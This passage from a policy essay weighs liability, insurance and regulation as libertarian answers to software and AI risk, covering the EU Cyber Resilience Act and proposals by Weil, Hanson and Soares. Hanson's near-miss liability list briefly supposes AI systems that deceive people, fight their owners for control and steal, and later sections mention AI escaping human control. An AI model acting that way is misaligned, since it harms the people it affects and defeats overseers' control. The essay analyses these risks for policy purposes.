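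Libertarians can reply, with good reason, that a government helped cause both attacks. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had discovered the flaw and written a program, EternalBlue, to exploit it. The Washington Post reported that the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years before warning Microsoft. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the program, and the attackers in both cases then used it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

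The agency gained intelligence by staying silent while computer owners everywhere bore the risk, so this was also an externality, with a government in the role of the factory. An earlier warning would have given people years to install the patch instead of two months. The case also undermines a common assumption in arguments for corrective taxes, that the government is a neutral party looking after the victims.

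But the reply doesn't excuse the owners who ignored a free patch for two months, and other attacks needed no government secret. In 2016 malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders, mostly by trying passwords set at the factory. That October people using it attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and many Americans could not reach Twitter or Netflix for hours. The harm was an almost pure externality, because it fell on other people while the cameras kept working and most of their owners probably never noticed.

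### What open-source software is worth to strangers

Software can also help people who never paid for it. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to measure this benefit in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). The usual method, multiplying price by quantity sold, gives zero for free software, so they estimated what it would cost to replace.

*The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) summarizes a study that used two sets of data. One came from companies that scan software for open-source parts, and showed which parts tens of thousands of firms build into their products. The other came from scans of nearly nine million websites. For each package, the researchers counted the lines of code, estimated how many hours a programmer would need to write them, and multiplied by wages around the world. Writing all the widely used packages once would cost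 about $4.2 billion, with a range of $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion depending on the assumptions. If every firm had to rewrite every package it used, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

The larger, more famous figure depends on the odd assumption that firms would write the same code an average of about 2,100 times. The open-source developer Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objected that if free software vanished, somebody would write each package once and sell it to everyone else. An appendix to the study gives a figure of just $177 million for that case. Whitacre also noted that the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source, had sponsored the research.

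Whitacre is right that $8.8 trillion is not what the world would lose. But $177 million is less than the study's own estimate of the cost of writing the code once, so it is hard to accept as the full value. Buyers also usually pay less for a product than it is worth to them. The true value is unknown but probably lies between the two figures. Even if it is near the lower one, the code would be worth far more to users than what they pay its developers.

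The study also found that about 3,000 programmers had written the code that accounts for more than 93% of the replacement cost and 96% of the value to users. This finding matters more for the law, because the loss could be large if a new legal risk frightened off a few hundred of them.

### Why accurate liability can still do harm

A volunteer might gain 5, in reputation and enjoyment, from publishing a program that benefits other people by 500. Without liability, the volunteer publishes it, for a total benefit of 505. If the program also has flaws that will cause 20 of expected harm, and the law makes the volunteer pay for that harm, publishing means a net loss of 15 for the volunteer, who therefore doesn't publish. The law then prevents 20 of expected harm but also prevents 505 in benefits.

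The court in this example correctly set liability equal to the harm. But the law makes the volunteer bear the external cost without giving them any of the external benefit. Pigou would have added a subsidy, and any amount above 15 would be enough.

Moving the liability to the users who profit would also work. If ten companies each gain 50 by building the program into products they sell, and each is liable for 2 of the harm, each still gains 48, so they will keep using the program. They also have a reason to look for its flaws.

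The figure of 5 suits a lone volunteer better than a company. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey with 567 usable responses, in which organisations estimated that they got back 2.5 times what they spent on contributing to open source. The foundation has an interest in a high estimate, and the organisations were judging their own spending. Still, companies that profit from contributing could bear some legal duties and continue to contribute.

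Exempting volunteers also removes a reason to be careful. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that much of the web used for encryption. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. A dozen or so technology companies then each promised at least $100,000 a year to support such projects, but only after the damage was done. Coase would have recognised this as a bargain, which was possible because it involved a few large companies rather than a million separate users.

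### How the European Union treats open source

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Its preamble justifies them by the costs that insecure products impose on "users and society" and by buyers' inability to judge security, so it relies on both externalities and poor information. Manufacturers must design products securely and deal with flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Where suitable, products must install security updates automatically by default, though owners may turn this off. In the example of the unpatched computer, the act thus makes patching easier for the owner but doesn't tax the owner for refusing.

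The first proposal, in September 2022, alarmed open-source developers. It exempted free software supplied outside a commercial activity, but suggested that selling technical support, a source of income for many maintainers, could make an activity commercial. A later parliamentary draft would also have treated recurring donations from companies as evidence of commercial activity. Critics warned that the rules could deter developers from releasing their work, according to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act*. *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a commentary written during the negotiations, criticized the competing drafts as ambiguous about open source.

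The developers got most of what they wanted in the final text. Free software counts as commercial only if its manufacturer makes money from it. Regular releases or funding from companies don't make a project commercial. People who contribute code to a project they don't control have no duties.

The act created the category of "open-source software steward" for legal persons, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it going. The provision reproduced in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to document a policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws, cooperate with the authorities, and report some flaws and incidents. The European Commission confirms that authorities can't fine stewards for breaking these rules.

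The preamble leaves some ambiguity, because it lists donations that exceed a project's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity but then says that accepting donations without aiming for profit isn't commercial. Under the Commission's July 2026 guidance, which Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises, a donation link doesn't make a project commercial even if it brings in more than the project costs, unless the donation is really a price for access. Offering optional paid support doesn't make it commercial either. If an individual publishes both a free and a paid version, the free one is exempt, but a company that does the same has a steward's duties for the free one. The guidance isn't binding, so a court could interpret the act more strictly.

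The burden falls mainly on companies that sell products, including products built from other people's free code. They must check the components they use, and Taylor Wessing's *Cyber security and open source software in products with digital elements* says they are ultimately responsible for compliance. The volunteer example supports this arrangement. The obvious gap is that the companies need not pay the people who maintain the free components.

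The revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, according to the European Parliament's summary, which the old rules had left unclear. Anyone harmed by defective software can therefore claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive doesn't cover free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* shows that the preamble of the 2022 draft already contained this exclusion and called source code "pure information". The final version puts the exclusion in Article 2, where it has more legal force.

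Under the European Union's corrected text, the directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have to write it into their own laws. Only individuals can claim under it, for injury, damage to personal property or the loss of personal data. It does not cover business losses, so Maersk could not have used it to recover anything.

The main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. Fines for breaking the act's rules can reach €15 million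 or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

TechTarget says that stewards have also had to report since September. That is doubtful, because the article that took effect in September covers only manufacturers' reports. Stewards have to report under Article 24, which takes effect in December 2027.

| Who | Duties as of December 2026 | Duties from 11 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor who doesn't control the project | None | None |
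| Individual who gives software away and makes no money from it | None | None |
| Steward | Reporting, if TechTarget is right | Security policy, cooperation and limited reporting, without fines |
| Company that sells a product containing software | Reporting, plus liability for defects in newly marketed products | Security requirements and support, usually for five years or more |

None of this stops anyone from running or altering a program at home. The act regulates what companies sell, which a free-software activist can accept much more easily than a rule about what owners may install. The act's costs will be clearer after 2027, when small software companies have to meet the full requirements.

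### Government failure

Critics of regulation often reply that a market failure doesn't justify a rule if the government would do worse. Coase made this point in 1960. The economist Harold Demsetz went further in 1969 and accused his colleagues of comparing real markets with an ideal government.

The unpatched computer shows how this could happen. The patch was worth 24, but patches sometimes go wrong. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. NotPetya itself arrived in an update. If a patch has a 1% chance of breaking the computer, at a cost of 1,000, its expected value falls from 24 to 14. At 3% the patch does more harm than good on average, and it is sensible for the owner to wait a week and see how it affects other computers. A regulator who punishes delay needs to know that percentage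 for many different machines, which is the kind of scattered knowledge that Hayek thought officials lack.

This reply depends on quantities, so each case has to be argued with numbers. It is strongest against detailed commands and much weaker against rules that let companies choose their own precautions. Van Eeten and Bauer suggested strengthening the ways a company already suffers for the harm it causes, so that governments need not decide "how secure is secure enough". US state laws that make organisations disclose data breaches are one example. In one study van Eeten and Bauer cite, companies that announced a security breach lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days, though some experts thought the effect would fade as breaches became less newsworthy.

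### Telling a real externality from disapproval

Libertarians also worry that anyone who wants to restrict something can call it an externality. A preacher might claim that blasphemous websites bring divine punishment on the whole town. A neighbour might say she is upset that people play violent games next door. Economic theory gives little reason to reject the second claim, because it usually takes people's preferences as given. If the neighbour would pay to make the games stop, her distress counts as a cost. Mill would have refused to count it, because otherwise other people's disapproval could justify restricting any private choice.

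One useful test is whether the harm would reach someone who had never heard of the activity or didn't mind it. Mirai made websites unreachable even for people who knew nothing about the cameras. The neighbour is distressed only because she knows about the games and disapproves of them. The preacher's claim passes the test, since a punishment would fall on believers and unbelievers alike, but it fails because nobody can show that towns with more blasphemy suffer more disasters.

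Anyone claiming a real externality should therefore identify a cause that sceptics can check and show that the harm rises and falls with the activity. Investigators traced the attack on Dyn to particular devices and passwords. If internet providers disconnect infected machines, spam from their networks should fall, and other networks can measure whether it does.

The loss must also be more than a transfer. When a free program takes customers from a company that sells a similar one, the company loses money, but its former customers save that money. Economists don't regard the company's loss as a reason to restrict the free program.

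Finally, anyone proposing a rule has to count the benefits to outsiders as well as the harm. When a researcher publishes the details of a security flaw, criminals can use them. Anderson and Moore describe work by Ashish Arora and colleagues, who found that public disclosure did increase attacks. But it also made software companies issue fixes faster, and the number of reported flaws declined over time. Because of these benefits, banning publication might still be wrong even though it harms some outsiders.

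## Compensation, liability and insurance as the libertarian answer to risk

Investigators could trace the attack on Dyn to particular cameras because it had already happened. A risk is harder for libertarians to handle because it may never turn into harm. Their usual answer is to let people take risks and make them pay for any harm that follows. This avoids the need for licences and inspectors, but it works only if whoever took the risk can pay.

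### Which risks violate rights

Few libertarians would forbid driving or allow someone to play Russian roulette on a stranger, so they need a principle that distinguishes the two. If putting people at risk without their consent always violates their rights, nobody may drive, since every trip carries a small chance of killing a pedestrian who never agreed to it. But if only actual harm violates rights, a man may load one bullet into a revolver, spin the cylinder, point the gun at a stranger and pull the trigger, and he wrongs her only if it fires.

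In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick looked for a rule for deciding which risky acts to allow. He considered a cut-off probability that would fall as the possible harm grew worse, but saw no principled way for a theory of natural rights to set the number. He also considered allowing any act as long as the person who does it compensates the victims, but rejected this partly because of the fear it would cause. If anyone could break a stranger's arm and then pay full compensation, everybody would live in fear, including people who were never attacked and so never compensated.

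Nozick concluded that people may prohibit some risky acts but must sometimes compensate those they stop. His example was an epileptic who might drive for years without hurting anyone. Driving is an important part of ordinary life, so people who forbid him to drive to protect themselves must compensate him for the disadvantage, such as the extra cost of taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers, because people don't generally do that. By this test, a government would owe people compensation for taking away their laptops, but probably wouldn't owe a company any for stopping it from training an exceptionally dangerous AI model.

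The economist Murray Rothbard argued in "Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution" (1982) that the law should act only against someone who invades another person's body or property, or threatens to do so by an overt act. The victim must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and a statistical correlation isn't enough. Under this rule, the law can stop a gunman, whose threat is direct and immediate, but not an ordinary driver. The rule would also have protected sellers of leaded petrol, because their victims lacked proof beyond reasonable doubt. A developer who releases a model with a 1% chance of helping somebody start an epidemic makes no overt threat, so the law could not act until people were ill. Rothbard thought the alternative was worse, because a government that may act on vague future threats can use them to excuse almost any tyranny.

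David Friedman, an economist who favours abolishing the state, doubted that rights alone could determine which risks people may impose on others. In the 1989 edition of *The Machinery of Freedom*, he pointed out that a powerful laser and a torch both send light onto a neighbour's door, but clearly only the laser violates her property rights. Every aircraft that takes off also has some chance of hitting any house within range, and if each householder could refuse consent, nobody could fly. Friedman concluded that libertarians have to consider consequences as well as rights.

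In a 2013 essay, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski argued against the non-aggression principle, the rule that nobody may start the use of force. He wrote that most people judge whether a risk is acceptable by how likely and how large the harm is, what benefit the activity brings, and whether there is a safer way to get that benefit. This is sensible, but regulators do the same when they weigh costs and benefits.

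Peter Railton criticised the whole approach on these grounds in "Locke, Stock, and Peril" (1985). He argued that a theory based on property boundaries forbids nearly all pollution and risk if applied strictly. If its defenders instead allow people to cross boundaries and pay afterwards, they need a further reason to think that payment makes up for the missing consent, and the theory of property doesn't supply one. His criticism is hard to answer in principle. In practice, many libertarians accept payment afterwards as the best available compromise, because it leaves the person taking the risk, rather than an official, to decide whether it is worth taking.

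### What a firm can lose

A simple model from the economics of law shows when payment afterwards is enough. A firm spends an amount x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm h. If the firm must pay for all of it, the firm chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × h.

This is also the total cost to society, so the firm takes the right amount of care. It stops spending on care when another dollar would reduce expected harm by less than a dollar.

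If the firm's assets, A, are smaller than the harm, it can't lose more than A. It then minimises

x + p(x) × A.

The firm now stops spending on care too early. When one more dollar of care would save the firm only a dollar, that dollar would still save society h/A dollars. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposes most AI regulation, uses an example in *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026) to explain why he supports a limited role for the state in this one area. He imagines that somebody uses a model released by Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion, in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Even if a court awarded the whole company to the victims, it would cover only 16% of their loss. A safeguard that cut the probability of the attack from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $25 billion to society (0.5% of $5 trillion) but only $4 billion to the company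 (0.5% of $800 billion). If the safeguard cost $10 billion, the company would therefore refuse to pay for it, even though society would gain a net $15 billion.

The real incentive is probably even weaker. Much of a technology company's market value comes from expected future profits, and those expectations would collapse after such an attack, so the victims would collect much less than $800 billion. Shareholders can lose only what they invested. The law professor Gabriel Weil added in Noema that a company already facing bankruptcy has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm might get. In Ball's example, an attack that did $50 trillion of damage would cost the company no more than one that did $5 trillion.

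The fullest dissent is Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI systems, though he says it did not finance the research. He found little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof, and he worries more about their race for market share, their overconfidence and their reluctance to pay for safety research that rivals can copy. But he deliberately did not estimate how large their liabilities might be. He instead compared the companies' ability to pay with the largest losses that commercial insurers cover, which are at most about $20 billion. A company worth $800 billion can pay for an accident of that size. Ball's example is 250 times larger, so he and Trout disagree less than they seem to.

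Evidence from other industries shows that firms respond to limits on what they can lose. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that companies seeking to escape liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Small firms have few assets for victims to seize, so a company can limit its losses by moving dangerous work into them. Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post a bond or similar security against environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, mostly small ones with worse environmental records, and environmental outcomes, including groundwater pollution, improved sharply.

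A solvent firm may also take too much risk because it misjudges the danger. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a developer who is more optimistic than the rest of society. Suppose a release would earn the developer 6 units, and society expects it to cause 10 units of harm to other people, but the developer expects only 2. Full liability doesn't stop the release, because the developer still expects to gain 4. A tax on expected harm could correct this only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to get a lower tax. In the model, the best policy is a limited test, after which a regulator decides whether to approve the system or withdraw it.

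This is a good reason to doubt that liability alone is enough, but the model assumes that society's estimate is the right standard. A defender of the knowledge argument would not trust regulators to supply that estimate. The model also assumes that a developer can undo an early release, which nobody can do once the weights are published.

### Shavell's four conditions

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out four factors for choosing between liability and safety regulation. Liability works better if the people who create a risk know more about it than a regulator does, and if regulation is expensive to administer, since courts get involved only after an accident. Regulation works better if those people couldn't pay for the harm, or if they would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm is widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace.

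| | Business software from a large seller | Advanced AI on its developer's servers | Open-weight model from a volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who knows the risk best** | Seller | Usually the developer | Often nobody, since strangers can alter it |
| **Ability to pay** | Usually good | Good for ordinary accidents, poor for the largest | Poor |
| **Chance of a successful lawsuit** | Fair, though contracts limit claims | Fair if records link the harm to the model | Low |
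| **Cost of regulating** | High, with many sellers | Low, with few developers | Very high |

For ordinary business software, the conditions mostly favour liability, and the European Union's new product rules partly follow that approach. For advanced AI, the conditions conflict because developers know most about their systems, which favours liability, but couldn't pay for the worst harms, which favours regulation. Neither approach suits volunteer developers well, since liability would threaten people who can't pay, and regulators would have to monitor an enormous number of people to be effective.

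Legal scholars have argued about which of the conditions matters most for AI. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung thought that liability should mainly fill gaps until governments write proper regulations. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, because it makes developers bear the risks they create for others. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he relied on the condition about knowledge, arguing that nobody, including the companies, yet knows which precautions would make an advanced system safe, so a government can't write them down. He said liability gives the companies a reason to find out, or to wait six months for better tools.

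Weil doesn't reject regulation, but he wants any new statute to state that complying with it doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge supports this position, but only for harms the company could pay for. For larger harms, the company may know exactly what to do and still find that doing it isn't worth the money.

### Compulsory insurance and state backing

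The standard remedy for a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes is to make it buy insurance. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 million of harm. Without insurance, its own expected loss is $10,000 a year. A policy that covers the full harm would cost at least $100,000 a year. If the firm halves the risk and the insurer can see this, the premium falls by $50,000, so the firm has the right incentive even though its assets haven't changed. The law must make the policy compulsory, because no sensible firm would pay $100,000 to remove a risk that costs it $10,000.

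A cautious insurer can also correct the developer's overconfidence in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues. An optimistic developer still has to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk, and insurers lose money if that estimate is too low. Trout lists other ways insurers have helped, such as auditing clients and paying for safety research. American car insurers finance an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

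Insurance can also make people careless, since somebody else will pay. Critics cite insurers who charged too little to win customers, or who encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout answers that insurance reduces harm only when insurers prevent more carelessness than they cause, and that this is most likely for rare, severe accidents that hurt outsiders. He recommends requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through one mutual insurer they own together. He would bar a company from meeting the requirement through an insurer it alone owns.

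The main obstacle is that the policies are too small. Trout estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of total cover. In Ball's example, such a policy would raise the victims' compensation from $800 billion to $820 billion, or from 16% to 16.4% of their loss. All US property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in reserves for unexpected claims, so even emptying those reserves would not cover the rest of the loss. Compulsory insurance would therefore do much more for small AI companies than for the largest ones, as Trout accepts.

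Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover a serious reactor accident in full. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now requires the operator of a large reactor to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what further help to give.

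The shared layer gives each operator a reason to worry about how the others run their plants, which is why Trout finds the arrangement attractive for AI. But the limit on liability subsidizes operators. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at nearly $190 billion, more than eleven times what the US system would pay. A libertarian should object that the act lets operators impose the rest of the risk on their neighbours without paying for it. Trout suggests in a footnote that the government could act as insurer of last resort for AI catastrophes and charge developers premiums that reflect the risk, which would in effect be a Pigouvian tax.

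Libertarians may also question how much compulsory insurance differs from a licence. A company that can't get a policy can't operate, so the insurer decides who may build the technology. But insurers can compete, and one that turns away safe customers loses business to the others, whereas a government licensing office has no competitors. A single mutual insurer, which Trout prefers, would remove this advantage.

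### Damages for near misses

Other proposals try to collect money from the accidents that leave a developer solvent. The economist Robin Hanson suggested one in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself so fast that its owners lose control. Hanson thinks this unlikely, but he reasoned that for each such disaster there should be many near misses in which the system tries something similar and fails. He would make owners strictly liable, meaning that they pay even if they were careful, and require them to have insurance. They would owe

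D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N counts how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It was acting as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
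- It stole other people's property.

Suppose M is $1 million and F is 2. An accident that does $10 million of harm then costs the owner $11 million if none of the conditions applies, $88 million if three do, and about $2.8 billion if all eight do. People who disagree about the danger can all accept the rule, because an owner whose system never misbehaves pays nothing beyond insurance. However, many ordinary AI products now act as agents and do a wide range of tasks. If those two features helped cause a minor mistake, such as booking the wrong flights, the owner would owe four times the usual amount. The conditions would need stricter definitions to pick out real near misses.

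The Bayesian Investor blog reviewed the plan in a post also titled *Foom Liability* (2023). Its author at first thought the plan amounted to a ban, then came to prefer it to one. He suggested requiring $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance for the most ambitious developers, and guessed that this would provide a tenth of the ideal incentive. He gave a 55% chance that companies would find ways around the requirement, and only a 10% chance that it would work roughly as intended. These numbers are one person's guesses, but evasion is a real problem, because a legislature would have to define which software needs insurance and companies would design their products to fall just outside the definition.

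Weil explains in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which nobody could pay compensation. He therefore proposes extra punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse. Rather than apply a fixed formula, the jury would estimate the uninsurable risk the developer took by releasing the system, and the damages would make the developer pay for that risk as well.

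In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. The expected number of deaths is 100 from the smaller disaster and about 8,000 from the larger. At $10 million a life, a figure US agencies use, the developer has imposed an expected loss of about $81 billion.

The damages needed in each lawsuit depend on how common near misses are. If the developer can expect a hundred near misses, $810 million in each case is enough. If there is a one in ten chance of a single near miss, the damages must be $810 billion, because nine times out of ten the developer pays nothing. That is slightly more than the value of the company in Ball's example, so the developer is judgment-proof again. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledged that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that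 are unlikely to give any warning.

Current US law is also an obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far the award may exceed ordinary compensation. Weil thinks the scheme can work even if juries are inaccurate, as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. That may be too optimistic when nobody has ever observed the disaster and each side hires its own experts.

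Others have adopted parts of the plan. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommended strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and wider punitive damages. It also recommended easing the rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars. By the time of a February 2026 talk advertised by Harvard College (2026), Weil was proposing insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous abilities.

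### Paying everyone in advance

Nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. In 2023, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that developers should pay in advance. He called this "apocalypse insurance", though it works more like buying permission. A company would pay each person now for the right to risk their life, and would pay more for greater risks.

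Soares argued that libertarian principles require companies to pay for the risks they impose on others. If a company keeps the gains when a gamble succeeds and strangers bear the loss when it fails, the company is in effect stealing from them. Aircraft also put people on the ground at risk, and a strict libertarian could charge airlines a tiny sum for that. Soares thought the sum for AI would be enormous because the danger is far greater.

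Critics, many of them sympathetic to his worries about AI, raised several objections:

- **Nobody agrees on the probability.** In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the typical superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The typical AI expert said 3%, which would make the charge about eight times larger.
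- **No company could afford it.** If the world is worth 20 times its annual output of roughly $105 trillion, a 0.38% chance of losing it costs about $8 trillion, or $104 billion a year until 2100. That leaves out the value of the lives. At only $1 million a person, they would add about $30 trillion.
- **Some people would never agree.** One person who refuses any price could stop the project, as Friedman's householders could stop all flights.
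- **Officials could abuse it.** Somebody has to set the charge before any harm has happened, and a government with that power could use it against any activity it disliked.

Another difficulty is how to count the technology's benefits. Soares suggested that companies might pay with part of the value their technology creates. But a company could then promise humanity 91% of an imagined future instead of 90%, and claim to have paid for everything without giving up a dollar today. If the law did not count the benefits, it might block a technology that most people would accept for its chance of curing diseases and ending poverty.

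Soares replied that he had not meant to offer a workable policy. He was claiming that risking other people's property without being able to pay is a kind of theft, and that a free market has to deal with it somehow. This answers the objection about cost, since an unaffordable payment doesn't give the company a right to take the risk for nothing. It does not answer the objection about probability, because a company that sincerely believes the risk is zero won't accept that it owes anything, and somebody has to overrule it.

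Soares doubts that the world could run such a scheme. He would prefer people to refuse to trade with companies that don't pay, but he supports an international shutdown of AI development enforced by states, because states are the only means available. The libertarian idea of compensation therefore leads him to support a far stricter ex ante rule than SB 1047. Rothbard would reject that starting point, since the threat is neither immediate nor overt. A follower of Nozick has weaker grounds to object, because Nozick allowed people to prohibit a sufficiently dangerous act even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

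### A volunteer who publishes a model

These proposals are mostly designed for large companies, and they work worst when applied to a person who alters an AI model at home, publishes the weights and moves on.

Suppose the volunteer has $50,000 in savings and the model might help someone do $100 million of harm. A week of testing would cut the probability of that harm from 1% to 0.5%. The testing would be worth $500,000 to society but only $250 to the volunteer, who can lose no more than their savings. Even a much richer volunteer would have little financial reason to spend the week on it.

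Publishing a model also ends the volunteer's control over it, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers can still respond to the threat of a lawsuit after release. Liability can therefore influence only the volunteer's decision to publish, which they make when they know least about what strangers will do with the model.

The victims would have trouble suing anyway. In the AXRP interview, Weil explained that if one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third sells it, a victim in most US states could collect the full damages from any company that shares responsibility. That company could then demand contributions from the others. With an open-weight model, the person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous and the person who used it may be a criminal abroad. The only defendant with money may be the company that published the original weights. It might then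 stop publishing weights, even if its own version was fairly safe.

Insurance doesn't solve this. The volunteer earns nothing from the model with which to pay a premium. An insurer could not inspect the thousands of people who download it or end its exposure to the risk at the end of the year. If the law required insurance for every release, it would in effect ban volunteers from publishing, including those whose models are harmless.

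Liability can therefore deter volunteers too much or too little. In the earlier example of a free program worth 500 to strangers, fear of paying for 20 of harm stopped a useful release. Liability deters too little when a volunteer publishes a very dangerous model, because the possible harm so far exceeds their savings that the threat of liability hardly grows with the danger. A legislature could excuse volunteers from liability for ordinary harms and use another rule for the few models that might do enormous damage, but it would need a way to identify those models before release.

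### What insurers offered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have started to sell cover for AI, while others have moved to exclude it. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers were sorting the risks by type:

- **Explicit cover.** The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured since 2018 against model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes. In April 2025 Armilla launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers, among other things, losses from a model's false statements. AIUC, Trout's employer, announced itself that July. The insurer Coalition covers responses to deepfakes.
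- **Silent exposure.** Older policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes or crime may cover a loss in which AI played a part, because nobody thought about AI when drafting them.
- **Exclusions.** Verisk, which writes standard forms that many US insurers use, produced clauses that remove generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed broader exclusions of its own.

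Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public statements, so their results don't show what a policy would pay in a particular case. They counted a risk as covered if an insurer's website named it, which probably makes coverage look broader than it is.

The amounts insured were also small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.006% of the loss in Ball's example.

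Insurers have good reason to be cautious about AI. They can cover house fires because fires in different homes are mostly independent, so the premiums from many houses pay for the few that burn. But thousands of companies may build products on the same AI model, and one fault in it could produce claims from all of them at once. Leung and colleagues regard this as the clearest new problem AI poses for insurance. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at a single company but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that hit many customers together.

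Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false statements and copyright claims. He considers it almost certain that these policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failures. Several harms that SB 1047 defined as critical fall under those exclusions.

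## When the harm is catastrophic and cannot be undone

Liability and insurance work only if somebody survives to collect the money, and trial and error also needs survivors to apply the lesson. If an engineered pandemic killed most people, or an AI system permanently escaped human control, there might be nobody left to compensate and no chance to try again. The case for letting people experiment and pay for their mistakes is weakest here, however well that approach works for ordinary software.

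Catastrophic harm is different from irreversible harm. A financial crash can destroy trillions of dollars, yet the economy may recover within a decade. A developer who publishes an embarrassing but harmless model can never recall it, but no law is needed to prevent its release. The argument for ex ante rules is strongest when a harm is both enormous and permanent. But irreversibility changes the right decision even for people who don't especially dread disasters.

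### Option value

In "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a government deciding whether to allow building on unspoilt land. The government can always allow building later, but it can't restore the wilderness afterwards. If it may learn more in the meantime, comparing only expected benefits and expected costs makes building now look better than it is. The comparison leaves out option value, which is the benefit of delaying an irreversible choice until more is known.

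Suppose releasing a product yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 5% chance that the product is dangerous, in which case releasing it does 300 of harm. Waiting one period means losing the first 10 but learning whether the product is dangerous.

| | Harmless (95%) | Dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, permanently | 20 | 20 − 300 = −280 | 5 |
| Wait, then release only if harmless | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
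| Release now, withdraw after 30 of harm | 20 | 10 − 30 = −20 | 18 |

A permanent release passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because it is worth 5 on average, but waiting is worth 4.5 more. If the developer can withdraw the product once the harm reaches 30, releasing it now is worth 18 and is better than waiting. The benefits and the chance of danger are the same in both cases, so the choice changes only because the developer can stop the harm in the second.

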